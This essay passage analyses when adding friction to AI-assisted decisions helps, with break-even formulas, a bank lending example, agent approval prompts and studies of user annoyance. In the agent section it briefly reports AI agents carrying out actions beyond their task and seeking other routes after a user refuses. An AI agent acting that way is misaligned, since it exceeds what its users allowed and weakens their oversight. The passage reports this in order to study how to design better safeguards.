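People reject a lot of good advice even without added friction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

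The officer can sometimes put off the decision by asking for another document, but an AI recommendation may make him less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people, who withheld judgment about 33 percentage points less often when they were shown AI advice. The share of correct answers also fell by 20 points, or 13 when something was at stake.

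The officer could also pass the application to a colleague. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes a rule under which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. Suppose each officer is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, their errors are independent, and nobody sees another answer before giving their own. The rule then produces the right decision 93% of the time. If the officers are right only 60% of the time, that falls to 79%, and the bank would do better to follow the AI alone.

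### The break-even accuracy

Whether friction improves decisions overall depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right.
- *g* is the gain from friction when the AI is wrong, measured as the increase in the share of correct decisions.
- *l* is the loss from friction when the AI is right, measured as the decrease in that share.

Friction raises accuracy only if the gain outweighs the loss:

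(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

Rearranging gives the highest AI accuracy at which friction still helps:

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

The meal experiment gives rough values for *g* and *l*. Buçinca and colleagues did not report accuracy on the questions that the AI got right, but it can be calculated from their other figures. With plain explanations, participants chose the right ingredient to remove on 56% of all questions and on 8% of the quarter that the AI got wrong, so their accuracy on the rest was (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%. With forcing, the figures were 57% and 27%, which give (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%. So *g* is 0.19, *l* is 0.05, and the break-even point is 0.19 / 0.24, or about 79%.

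The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, just below that point, so forcing made little difference overall. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and *g* and *l* had stayed the same, then for every 100 suggestions, forcing would have gained about one correct decision from the five wrong suggestions and lost nearly five from the 95 right ones, lowering accuracy by about four percentage points.

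The table shows the same calculation for the complete meal decision and for Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary radiologists, where the friction was having to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

| Decision | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Break-even AI accuracy | Effect if the AI were right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove | 19 points | 5 points | 79% | 3.8 points lower |
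| Ingredient and replacement | 6 points | 4.7 points | 56% | 4.1 points lower |
| Findings on dog X-rays | 4 points | 2 points | 67% | 1.7 points lower |

These figures illustrate the method and are not a basis for a bank's policy. The five-point loss in the first row is inferred from rounded averages, and nobody tested whether it was significant. The break-even point is also sensitive to small errors. With the same *g*, it would be 89% if forcing had raised overall accuracy by three points instead of one, and 71% if forcing had lowered accuracy by one point.

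Some friction may cause almost no loss. When Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time with the AI's prediction, participants rejected more of the planted errors without disagreeing with the AI more often in general. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* found no significant differences in underreliance between the designs it compared. If *l* is zero, friction helps at any accuracy below 100%, though it still takes time.

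The values of *g* and *l* may also change as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking a very accurate AI may become harder. In image-labeling experiments, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed targets more often when targets were rarer. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when they made up 10% of the images. But false alarms also became less common. If officers respond similarly to a very accurate AI, friction might catch fewer of its errors but also cause fewer mistaken rejections, so the break-even point could move either way.

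The person's own ability matters too. *Beyond AI advice* includes a formula for the accuracy of someone who answers first and then decides whether to follow the AI. Suppose friction lowers the chance that this person switches to wrong advice by *x*, and the chance of switching to right advice by *y*. With *h* as the person's accuracy alone, the formula implies that friction helps only if

*h*(1 − *p*)*x* > (1 − *h*)*py*

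If the AI is right 90% of the time, an officer who is right 80% of the time without it benefits when *x* is more than 2.25 times *y*. For an officer who is right half the time, *x* has to be more than nine times *y*. The same step could therefore help an experienced officer and harm a new one.

### Unequal stakes

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. If following a wrong recommendation costs *W* and rejecting a right one costs *R*, friction is worthwhile only if

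(1 − *p*)*gW* > *plR*

With the meal experiment's *g* and *l* and an AI that is right 95% of the time, *W* has to be more than five times *R*. The time that friction takes makes the required ratio even higher.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that for community health workers in India, acting on a wrong chatbot answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. This is a good argument where the usual care is good. But although rejecting a correct answer leaves the patient no worse off than having no chatbot, the patient still loses any benefit the answer would have brought.

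For a bank, the cost of each kind of mistake depends on what the AI recommends. Suppose a default costs $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000 in lost profit. When the AI recommends granting a loan, following a wrong recommendation leads to a default, and rejecting a right one loses a good borrower. When it recommends refusal, the costs are reversed. If the AI is right 95% of the time in both cases and the meal experiment's figures apply, friction before granting a loan saves the bank about $48 per application, but friction before refusing one costs it about $466. These figures leave out the harm to applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses, which could justify friction even when it loses the bank money.

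The condition for sharing has the same form. Let *t* be the proportion of true posts among those people are about to share. Friction stops a fraction *a* of the false posts and a fraction *b* of the true ones. If sharing a false post does harm *H* and sharing a true one has value *V*, friction is worthwhile only if

(1 − *t*)*aH* > *tbV*

Suppose 95% of the posts are true, and a prompt stops 10% of the false ones and 1% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 posts, it stops 5 false ones and 9 or 10 true ones. The prompt is worthwhile if a false post does about twice as much harm as a true one does good. This condition is much easier to meet than the officer's, because *V* is often small when other people are sharing the same story, whereas *R* is the harm from a wrong decision. Experiments on accuracy prompts also found no significant fall in the sharing of true posts. But since true posts are much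 more common, even a fall too small for an experiment to detect could cancel some of the benefit.

### Friction only where it is likely to help

The main reply to the break-even problem is to use friction only on selected decisions, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested. The relevant figure is then the AI's accuracy on those decisions, which may be well below its overall accuracy.

Suppose the bank's AI is right on 95 of 100 applications and marks ten as uncertain, including three of its five errors. It is right on 70% of the marked applications, below the meal experiment's break-even point of 79%. Adding friction to those ten would result in about 0.2 more correct decisions, while adding it to all 100 would result in about four fewer. Even if the AI marked exactly the five it got wrong, friction would add only about one correct decision. In that case friction would be unnecessary, because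 the software could reverse those five recommendations.

The first requirement is a reliable sign that a prediction may be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a form of selective friction that shows uncertain predictions with a yellow flag. It assumes that decision-makers know what the flag means and that the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated, so that predictions with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Even then, a model can be confidently wrong, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes, and such errors would carry no flag.

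People also have to use the warning well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on only 46 of them, so the selection worked. But one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by a nonsignificant 5.3 points on the others. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

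Withholding doubtful predictions keeps them from influencing people but can lead to other errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made better decisions when the AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong than when it showed them, but they also missed more conditions that needed treatment. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

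Applications without a flag could likewise look safer than they are. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two AI assessments of a car, one based on its photos and the other on its specifications. People followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although its advice was no more accurate in those cases. Disagreement did not change their decisions. A bank should therefore check whether officers become less careful with unflagged applications.

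### Adapting to the person

Software can also adjust friction to the user. Collins and colleagues used quiz scores to decide who saw their second button. The quiz had just five questions per topic, so luck could affect who saw it. Someone who knows 60% of the answers has about a one in three chance of getting at least four right. Reminders about the model's weaknesses may also affect users' opinions of it too broadly. Participants in the friction group gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic, which may explain why they consulted it less even on the topic without a second button.

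*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted AI assistance to how much people trusted the AI at the time. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct answers when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

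In a test with science questions, a forced ten-second wait after the AI's answer appeared reduced overreliance among people whose trust was above eight. For people whose trust was below five, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance, but short explanations supporting the AI's answer worked better. In a separate test, reasons why the AI might be wrong helped more when shown only at moments of high trust than when shown every time.

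These results are among the best evidence that friction should vary, but the conditions were favorable. Participants reported their trust after every question, and the researchers could not predict it well from behavior alone. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Each group had only 20 to 30 people.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the decisions of 142 people choosing exercise plans to train software on when to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation on request or nothing. In tests with 316 and 964 people, the version designed for accuracy led to better decisions than any fixed kind of help. But the researchers had told the software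 whether the AI was right on each question, and it mostly learned to show right recommendations and hide wrong ones. The results therefore indicate what adaptive support could achieve with information that a bank's software would lack.

Friction can instead end once the person has done enough work. In the essay experiment by Su and colleagues, some writers had to start their own argument before the AI would draft text. They spent longer on their essays than people with an ordinary chatbot but then judged a set of AI-written passages faster, and total time did not differ significantly. They also sent the AI more prompts than people whose access unlocked on a matched timer, but the researchers recruited the timer group later, so this comparison was not fully randomized. Requiring writers to start their own argument did not make them decline help, which avoids much of the loss in the break-even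 condition.

### Skills and accountability

A bank might accept less accurate decisions now so that its officers stay able to judge applications themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that losing a narrow skill to a reliable tool, as with mental arithmetic and calculators, matters less than losing judgment to AI that still makes mistakes. It also warns that organizations using the same system can repeat the same errors. Officers who can work without the AI give the bank some protection against those errors.

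Friction may be a poor way to teach, though. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues found it harder to improve learning than accuracy. In their larger experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but also followed the AI's errors more often. Officers could instead practice on old applications, where mistakes would harm nobody. If the bank wanted them to practice on live cases, requiring this for one application in ten would limit the loss in the 95% example to about 0.4 percentage points.

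Chen and Gero measured another possible benefit, the feeling that a piece of writing is one's own. All six of their friction designs increased this feeling, and all six also increased workload and time. A writer may reasonably value the feeling even if her text is no better, but a loan applicant gains nothing when a loan officer feels that the decision is his own.

Accountability is a stronger reason for friction in lending. An officer who has recorded his reasons can explain a refusal to the applicant, and the bank can check whether those reasons are sound. But he needs enough time to form them. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical agency where applications triple and better screening halves the error rate, yet harmful approvals still rise by half. If the bank gives an officer more files than he can read, requiring his signature makes him responsible for errors he had no real chance to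 catch.

### Sending an AI-drafted reply

Some uses of AI combine features of sharing a post and taking advice. Suppose an AI drafts an officer's reply to a customer who has asked about a late fee. The officer can read the draft before sending it, and any mistake in it will reach someone else, as with a post. But the customer needs an answer, so an officer who discards the draft has to write another, which may be worse.

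He can also correct the draft, an option that experiments on accepting or rejecting advice usually leave out. Friction is most useful here if it encourages correction, for example through a question about which charge on the account the reply explains. A short delay before sending also does little harm, as long as the message still goes out.

### Reposting an AI summary

Suppose the woman with the budget story asks a chatbot to summarize a report on a new tax rule and is about to post the summary. If a prompt makes her decide against posting it, little is lost, because her followers can read about the rule elsewhere. The same condition holds when people decline to share stories on social media, so the evidence from social media is relevant here.

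But she may also have decided from the summary that she does not need to file a form. A prompt before posting comes too late to affect that decision, unless it makes her doubt the summary. If the summary was right, that doubt could lead her to file a form she doesn't need. A link to the relevant passage of the report would help with both decisions, because she could check the claim before acting on it or sharing it.

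### Approving an AI agent's next action

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask permission along the way. Refusing permission is like not sharing a post, in that the action doesn't happen, but it also leaves the task unfinished. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, which is a problem if the user objected to the goal rather than the method.

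Asking about every step can teach people to approve without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not clearly explain what the action would do. Asking only at selected points does not guarantee careful answers either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users set rules in advance for when an agent must ask. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

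One reason may be that actions are harder to judge than posts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts evaluating a search result with keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. An approval prompt that shows only the next command gives the user little basis for judging it.

For mistakes users can undo, the timing of checks is partly a question of efficiency. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled the time users spend confirming an agent's work, finding errors, correcting them and redoing steps. They then compared checks at calculated points with a single check at the end. Among 48 participants, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred them.

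A simplified version of this reasoning shows what happens as agents improve. Suppose each check takes *c* seconds and catches any error, each step takes *r* seconds to redo, and the agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of steps. With a check every *k* steps, an error spoils about *k*/2 steps on average before the user finds it. The cost per step is roughly *c*/*k* + *erk*/2, which is lowest when

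*k* = √(2*c* / *er*)

If a check takes 20 seconds and redoing a step takes 10, the user should check about every 10 steps when the agent errs on 4% of them, and every 20 steps when it errs on 1%.

This calculation doesn't work for irreversible actions, for which *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but it found no commercial product using that approach as of May 2026.

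Even when an action is irreversible, refusing it does more harm in some cases than in others. If the bank's agent is about to email 500 customers about a rate change, waiting an hour for someone to check the figures does little harm, and a wrong message would be hard to take back. If it is about to block a payment that looks fraudulent, waiting an hour could let the money leave the account. Blocking the payment while an officer checks it would be safer, provided the bank can release it afterward.

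## Why users dislike friction and how much that matters

Premise 5 of the argument from social media is that people will put up with friction. But a loan officer who finds a step irritating may rush through it, find a way around it or stop using the tool. Researchers often report that users dislike friction, but they mean different things by "dislike", and most studies end too soon to show whether people would keep using the tool.

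### What "less pleasant" can mean

Studies of AI advice and scrolling have measured at least five kinds of dislike.

| Complaint | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is more complex | Buçinca and colleagues | People rated forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations |
| The task takes more effort | Ghosh and colleagues | No significant difference in mental workload |
| The tool is frustrating | Chen and Gero | Average frustration rose with all six designs |
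| The AI seems less trustworthy | Buçinca and colleagues | Trust fell clearly only among people who enjoy effortful thinking |
| People stop using the tool | Haliburton and colleagues | About a quarter of one sec users stopped for two days or more at least once |

A user can have one of these complaints without the others. For example, an officer may find a form tedious and still trust the AI. Only the last row of the table describes what people did, and that study excluded anyone who had already deleted the app.

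### Six chatbots and writing alone

Chen and Gero measured several of these reactions in the same people. Their 24 participants each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as universal basic income. They wrote one with an ordinary chatbot, one alone and one with each of six friction designs:

- **Minimum prompt:** They had to write at least 20 words, and the chatbot's reply was only about half as long as their prompt.
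- **Draft first:** They wrote a tentative answer to their own question, and the chatbot then commented on it and added ideas.
- **Held keys:** The reply stayed blurred unless they held down four keys, which took both hands.
- **Timed view:** The reply appeared for 15 seconds at a time, and they could not copy it.
- **One sentence:** The chatbot wrote a single sentence per reply.
- **Questions only:** The chatbot replied with questions and gave no answers.

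After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and how strongly they felt the text was their own. At the end of the session, they did 50 arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory, then tried to reproduce what they had written. The table shows the average increase over the ordinary chatbot. Workload is the average of five ratings, including frustration.

| Condition | Workload | Frustration | Ownership (1 to 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
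|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum prompt | +5.7 | +7.6 | +1.9 | +0.23 |
| Timed view | +5.7 | +7.5 | +1.2 | +0.29 |
| Questions only | +5.6 | +6.5 | +2.3 | +0.40 |
| One sentence | +4.6 | +5.8 | +1.4 | +0.21 |
| Held keys | +4.6 | +5.7 | +1.0 | +0.23 |
| Draft first | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.07 |
| Writing alone | +3.4 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.50 |

Drafting first was the least frustrating of the six friction designs and the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that once participants had contributed an idea, the chatbot still gave them finished prose they could adopt without reading closely. With the minimum prompt, by contrast, participants always had to write more than the chatbot did.

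Writing alone led to the best recall and was less frustrating than any of the friction designs, so a design doesn't have to annoy people to do any good. Mental demand rose by about as much when people wrote alone (6.7 points) as with the timed view (6.6), yet frustration rose more than four times as much with the timed view. People seem to mind effort less when it goes into the task. One participant said that having to reopen the reply before finishing it was "a waste of time". Another complained that supplying 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off".

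Participants took an average of 3.2 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and 4.5 minutes alone, while the averages with friction ranged from just over five minutes to about six and a half. A participant annoyed by the friction could have saved time by ignoring the chatbot, and one did ignore it, saying of the timed view, "I just wrote it myself." A loan officer who stops using his AI tool also avoids the annoyance, but he loses the AI's accuracy. In the meal experiment, where people struggled to judge carbohydrates without help, they preferred even the forcing designs to having no AI.

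Some participants kept using the chatbot but got around the friction. One padded short prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Others adapted in ways that involved more thought. When the chatbot replied in single sentences, people sent about six prompts per paragraph instead of two, and one asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation and evidence.

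These results come from a single short paragraph per design, so they capture first impressions. Chen and Gero did not grade the paragraphs, and participants rated their own performance about the same in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether the friction improved the writing enough to justify it. The experiment also did not test whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes, which a bank would want drafting first to help them do.

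### Annoyance on social media

Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, asked 1,004 people in the United States to view 18 posts in simulated versions of TikTok, Telegram or X. Half the posts contained misinformation. Some participants saw warnings on the false posts, in the form of a professional fact-check, a note by other users or a list of suspicious features such as dramatic music. Others received an accuracy prompt, which made them rate each false post's accuracy before continuing.

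Participants found the three kinds of warning more helpful than the accuracy prompt, but also more annoying. The annoyance is surprising, because only the prompt stopped people from moving on. Perhaps people dislike being corrected more than being asked a question, although the experiment did not test this. The ratings suggest that people can find a design both useful and irritating, so a bank that asks its officers only whether a step annoys them will not learn whether they also find it useful.

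None of the designs significantly reduced how willing people were to share the false posts. The professional fact-checks and lists of suspicious features did make people rate false posts as less accurate, and users' notes had a weaker effect.

Hartwig and colleagues also tested versions that made mistakes on five of the 18 posts, missing three false ones and flagging two true ones. People rated these versions as less helpful and more annoying, and the effects on accuracy ratings were no longer significant. Some of that loss may have occurred simply because a third of the false posts now had no warning. Still, the higher annoyance is a concern for friction that appears only on doubtful recommendations. If a bank's software stops an officer on ten uncertain applications and the AI was right about seven of them, most of the interruptions will seem unnecessary to him.

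Acceptance depends on perceived fairness as well as annoyance. King (2026), in *How Fairness, Effectiveness, & Intrusiveness Shape Public Support*, reports that Americans' support for measures against misinformation depends more on whether the measures seem fair than on whether people expect them to work. Fairness could also matter inside a bank, for instance if only some officers had to fill in a tedious form.

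### Is dislike the price of thinking?

If people find thinking unpleasant, complaints may be a sign that friction is working. In a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, for example, university physics students learned more from working through problems in class than from polished lectures, but felt that they had learned less. A school that chose teaching methods by student ratings would have picked the lectures.

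The same could be true of AI tools that require effort from their users. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which almost 1,000 Turkish high school students practiced math. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, while those with an AI tutor that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the drop. A student who compared the two tools during practice could easily have preferred the one that harmed her learning.

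But thinking doesn't have to be unpleasant. OpenAI also cites a randomized Harvard study in which students using a carefully designed AI physics tutor had more than twice the median learning gains of students in an active-learning class, and reported higher engagement and motivation. Complaints are also weak evidence that people are thinking. One of Chen and Gero's participants said the held keys and the timed view left them occupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info", which distracted them from developing ideas. If officers complain about a new step, the bank still has to check whether they catch more errors.

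### When people leave

The students in Deslauriers and colleagues' study could not easily switch classes, but people can leave a chatbot in seconds. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, says consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands are beneficial. He expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more willing to accept friction.

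The benefit of a voluntary design depends on how well it works and how many people keep using it. Suppose one design prevents 30% of its users' mistakes but only 20% of people keep using it, while a milder one prevents 10% and 80% keep using it. If everyone makes mistakes equally often, the milder design prevents more mistakes overall, 8% compared with 6%.

It also matters which users reject friction. Suppose that 50 careful users make two mistakes each and 50 careless users make ten each, for a total of 600, and that friction halves the mistakes of anyone who keeps it. It would prevent 50 mistakes if only the careful users kept it, and 250 if only the careless ones did. *Drag or Traction* gives some reason to fear that the careless users will be the ones to reject it. In the study, six designers used an AI tool that hid every second word, revealed its text slowly or described ideas in cryptic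 metaphors. One designer, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, rejected all three kinds of friction as "just annoying". Another found the metaphors freeing because they didn't supply the answer.

With only six people, this is little more than an anecdote. The meal experiment suggests the opposite, since people who enjoyed effortful thinking liked the forcing designs less.

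Larger studies of students confirm that many people avoid help that makes them work. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that when AI tutors tried to guide students, 49.0% ignored the guidance, 20.8% reworded their questions to avoid it and 18.3% asked directly for the answer. These students were still using the tutor, so counting its users would not have revealed the problem.

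Evidence that friction leads people to use another tool is weaker. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 132 programming students used AI assistants that either gave direct help or asked guiding questions. Among students whose assistant asked questions and had full information about the problem, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The 23% represents seven students, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

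People may also leave for reasons unrelated to friction, since many people try any new tool once. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) reports that 60.8% of the 11,406 students offered an AI tutor at several institutions tried it. The number of users peaked early in the semester and then fell, while a smaller group used the tutor more and more.

People who like a tool won't necessarily choose it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students rated an interactive AI version of a worked example favorably when they had to use it. When they later chose their own help for a homework problem, most picked an ordinary worked example with the full solution, and few picked the AI version. The researchers suggest that students weighed usefulness against effort, but did not test this. For an optional tool, people's everyday choices are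 better evidence of whether they will use it than their ratings after a trial.

### A poor fit with the task

A third explanation is that people dislike friction when it makes them do work they don't need to do. Chen and Gero favor this account. One of their participants already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, but the questions-only chatbot kept challenging the argument. The same questions might have helped someone who had not yet formed a view. Another participant found such questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing.

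The idea also explains some of the differences between people. One designer in *Drag or Traction* always scanned AI text for keywords, so hiding every second word barely affected her, but the person who copied whole ideas could not work with those words hidden.

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to students who ignore a tutor's guidance. A student may welcome a hint while working through a difficulty but need a direct answer after being stuck for hours. On this account, the remedy is to time the guidance better. For example, a bank might ask an officer for his view before he has formed one, and let him skip the question if he has already written a full assessment elsewhere.

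But people can have several goals at once, and a step may fit one and obstruct another. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* found that students moved from exploring ideas toward extracting answers when assessments approached. A hint the night before a deadline fits the goal of learning the subject but not that of finishing the assignment. An officer who wants to clear 40 files by five o'clock will find that almost any question gets in his way. His complaint may be a reason to give him fewer files so that he can answer the question properly.

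The bank should respond differently to each of the three explanations. If officers dislike the step because thinking takes effort, the bank should keep it and explain its purpose. If they are evading the step, the bank should measure how often they do so and try something milder. If the step duplicates work, the bank should move or remove it. Interviews alone may not distinguish these cases, because an officer can describe all of them as "annoying". The bank could compare the same officers' complaints at different stages of their work and under light and heavy workloads.

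### Friction that people switch on themselves

Voluntary friction avoids part of the problem, since people who dislike it can leave it off. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, guides users through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. OpenAI built it by giving its ordinary model written instructions, and *Introducing study mode* described a plan to train the behavior into the models later. *TeachLM* (2025) found that the early version still gave answers away with little prompting.

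OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people turn on Study Mode. It counts up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test themselves, which suggests some demand for practice. But that figure does not measure Study Mode use, and OpenAI says its wider analysis of schoolwork does not yet separate productive practice from looking for quick answers.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) provides better information about what happens when students are offered Study Mode. It describes a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. OpenAI offered Study Mode to some of them, while a control group used ordinary online resources and no AI. OpenAI compared everyone offered the mode with the control group, regardless of how much they used it, so the result reflects both how much students used the mode and how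 much it helped them.

In microeconomics, students with Study Mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into study time. The control group had no AI, so the trial cannot show whether the guiding questions helped or whether ordinary ChatGPT would have done as well. Comparing Study Mode with ordinary ChatGPT would isolate the effect of the friction, and a later test without AI would show whether the friction had helped students learn more.

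Study Mode is becoming less voluntary for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, that the company automatically applies to users it believes are under 18. OpenAI says this version can recognize when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set hours when Study Mode is on by default. A student who sets these hours herself is committing in advance, much as one sec's users decide beforehand which apps it will interrupt. If her parents set them, she has not chosen the friction and may be more inclined to evade it.

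OpenAI reported in an October update that teenagers were using Study Mode. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article about the update on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, doesn't give the number of teenagers who used it. The article does report that in teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, nearly half of users paused or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group that received no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

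### Who bears the cost of mistakes

How much a user's dislike should count depends on who is harmed when she skips the friction. Suppose a step reduces the chance of a mistake by *r* and costs the user *C* in time and annoyance. A mistake does harm *U* to the user and harm *O* to other people. She has a reason of her own to keep the step if

*rU* > *C*

but it is worthwhile overall if

*r*(*U* + *O*) > *C*

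When someone writes a private essay, *O* is close to zero and the two conditions are nearly the same. If she prefers the ordinary chatbot, designers have little reason to overrule her, although they can tell her that she may remember less of what she writes. A student's choice is harder to respect, because she avoids the effort tonight and does worse on an exam next month.

In lending, the loan officer bears the cost of friction, but the applicant may get most of the benefit. Say a step costs the officer the equivalent of $1 per application and prevents two wrong refusals in every 1,000. A wrong refusal costs him $50 in trouble with his manager and costs the applicant $5,000. On average, the step saves him 10 cents per application and saves applicants $10. He would switch it off, even though its total benefit is about ten times its cost. *Drag or Traction* recommends that friction always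 have a way out, which makes sense for designers looking for ideas. When the decision is about someone else's loan, it is harder to justify letting the officer skip the step whenever he feels like it.

The bank can require him to complete the step, but it can't make him think. His dislike is therefore more a warning that he may fill the box with nonsense than a reason to remove the step. The bank could reduce *C* by asking one specific question about the file, or increase *U* by having a colleague read a sample of the answers. It should also count the time the step takes as part of his workload, so that he doesn't have to choose between finishing his files and answering honestly.

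On social media, most of the harm from a false post falls on readers, while the person sharing it faces the friction. The platform decides whether to add that friction, and may lose activity if it does. In ATHENE's *New study* (2026), an interview about the experiment on annoyance, Katrin Hartwig says that platforms have their own interests and will not automatically adopt what researchers find. She suggests browser extensions or apps that people could use on any platform, and her group has built a simple demonstration that assesses TikTok videos users send to it. Such a tool doesn't need a platform's consent, but it reaches only people who want their posts checked, and the readers who would benefit most can't turn it on for them.
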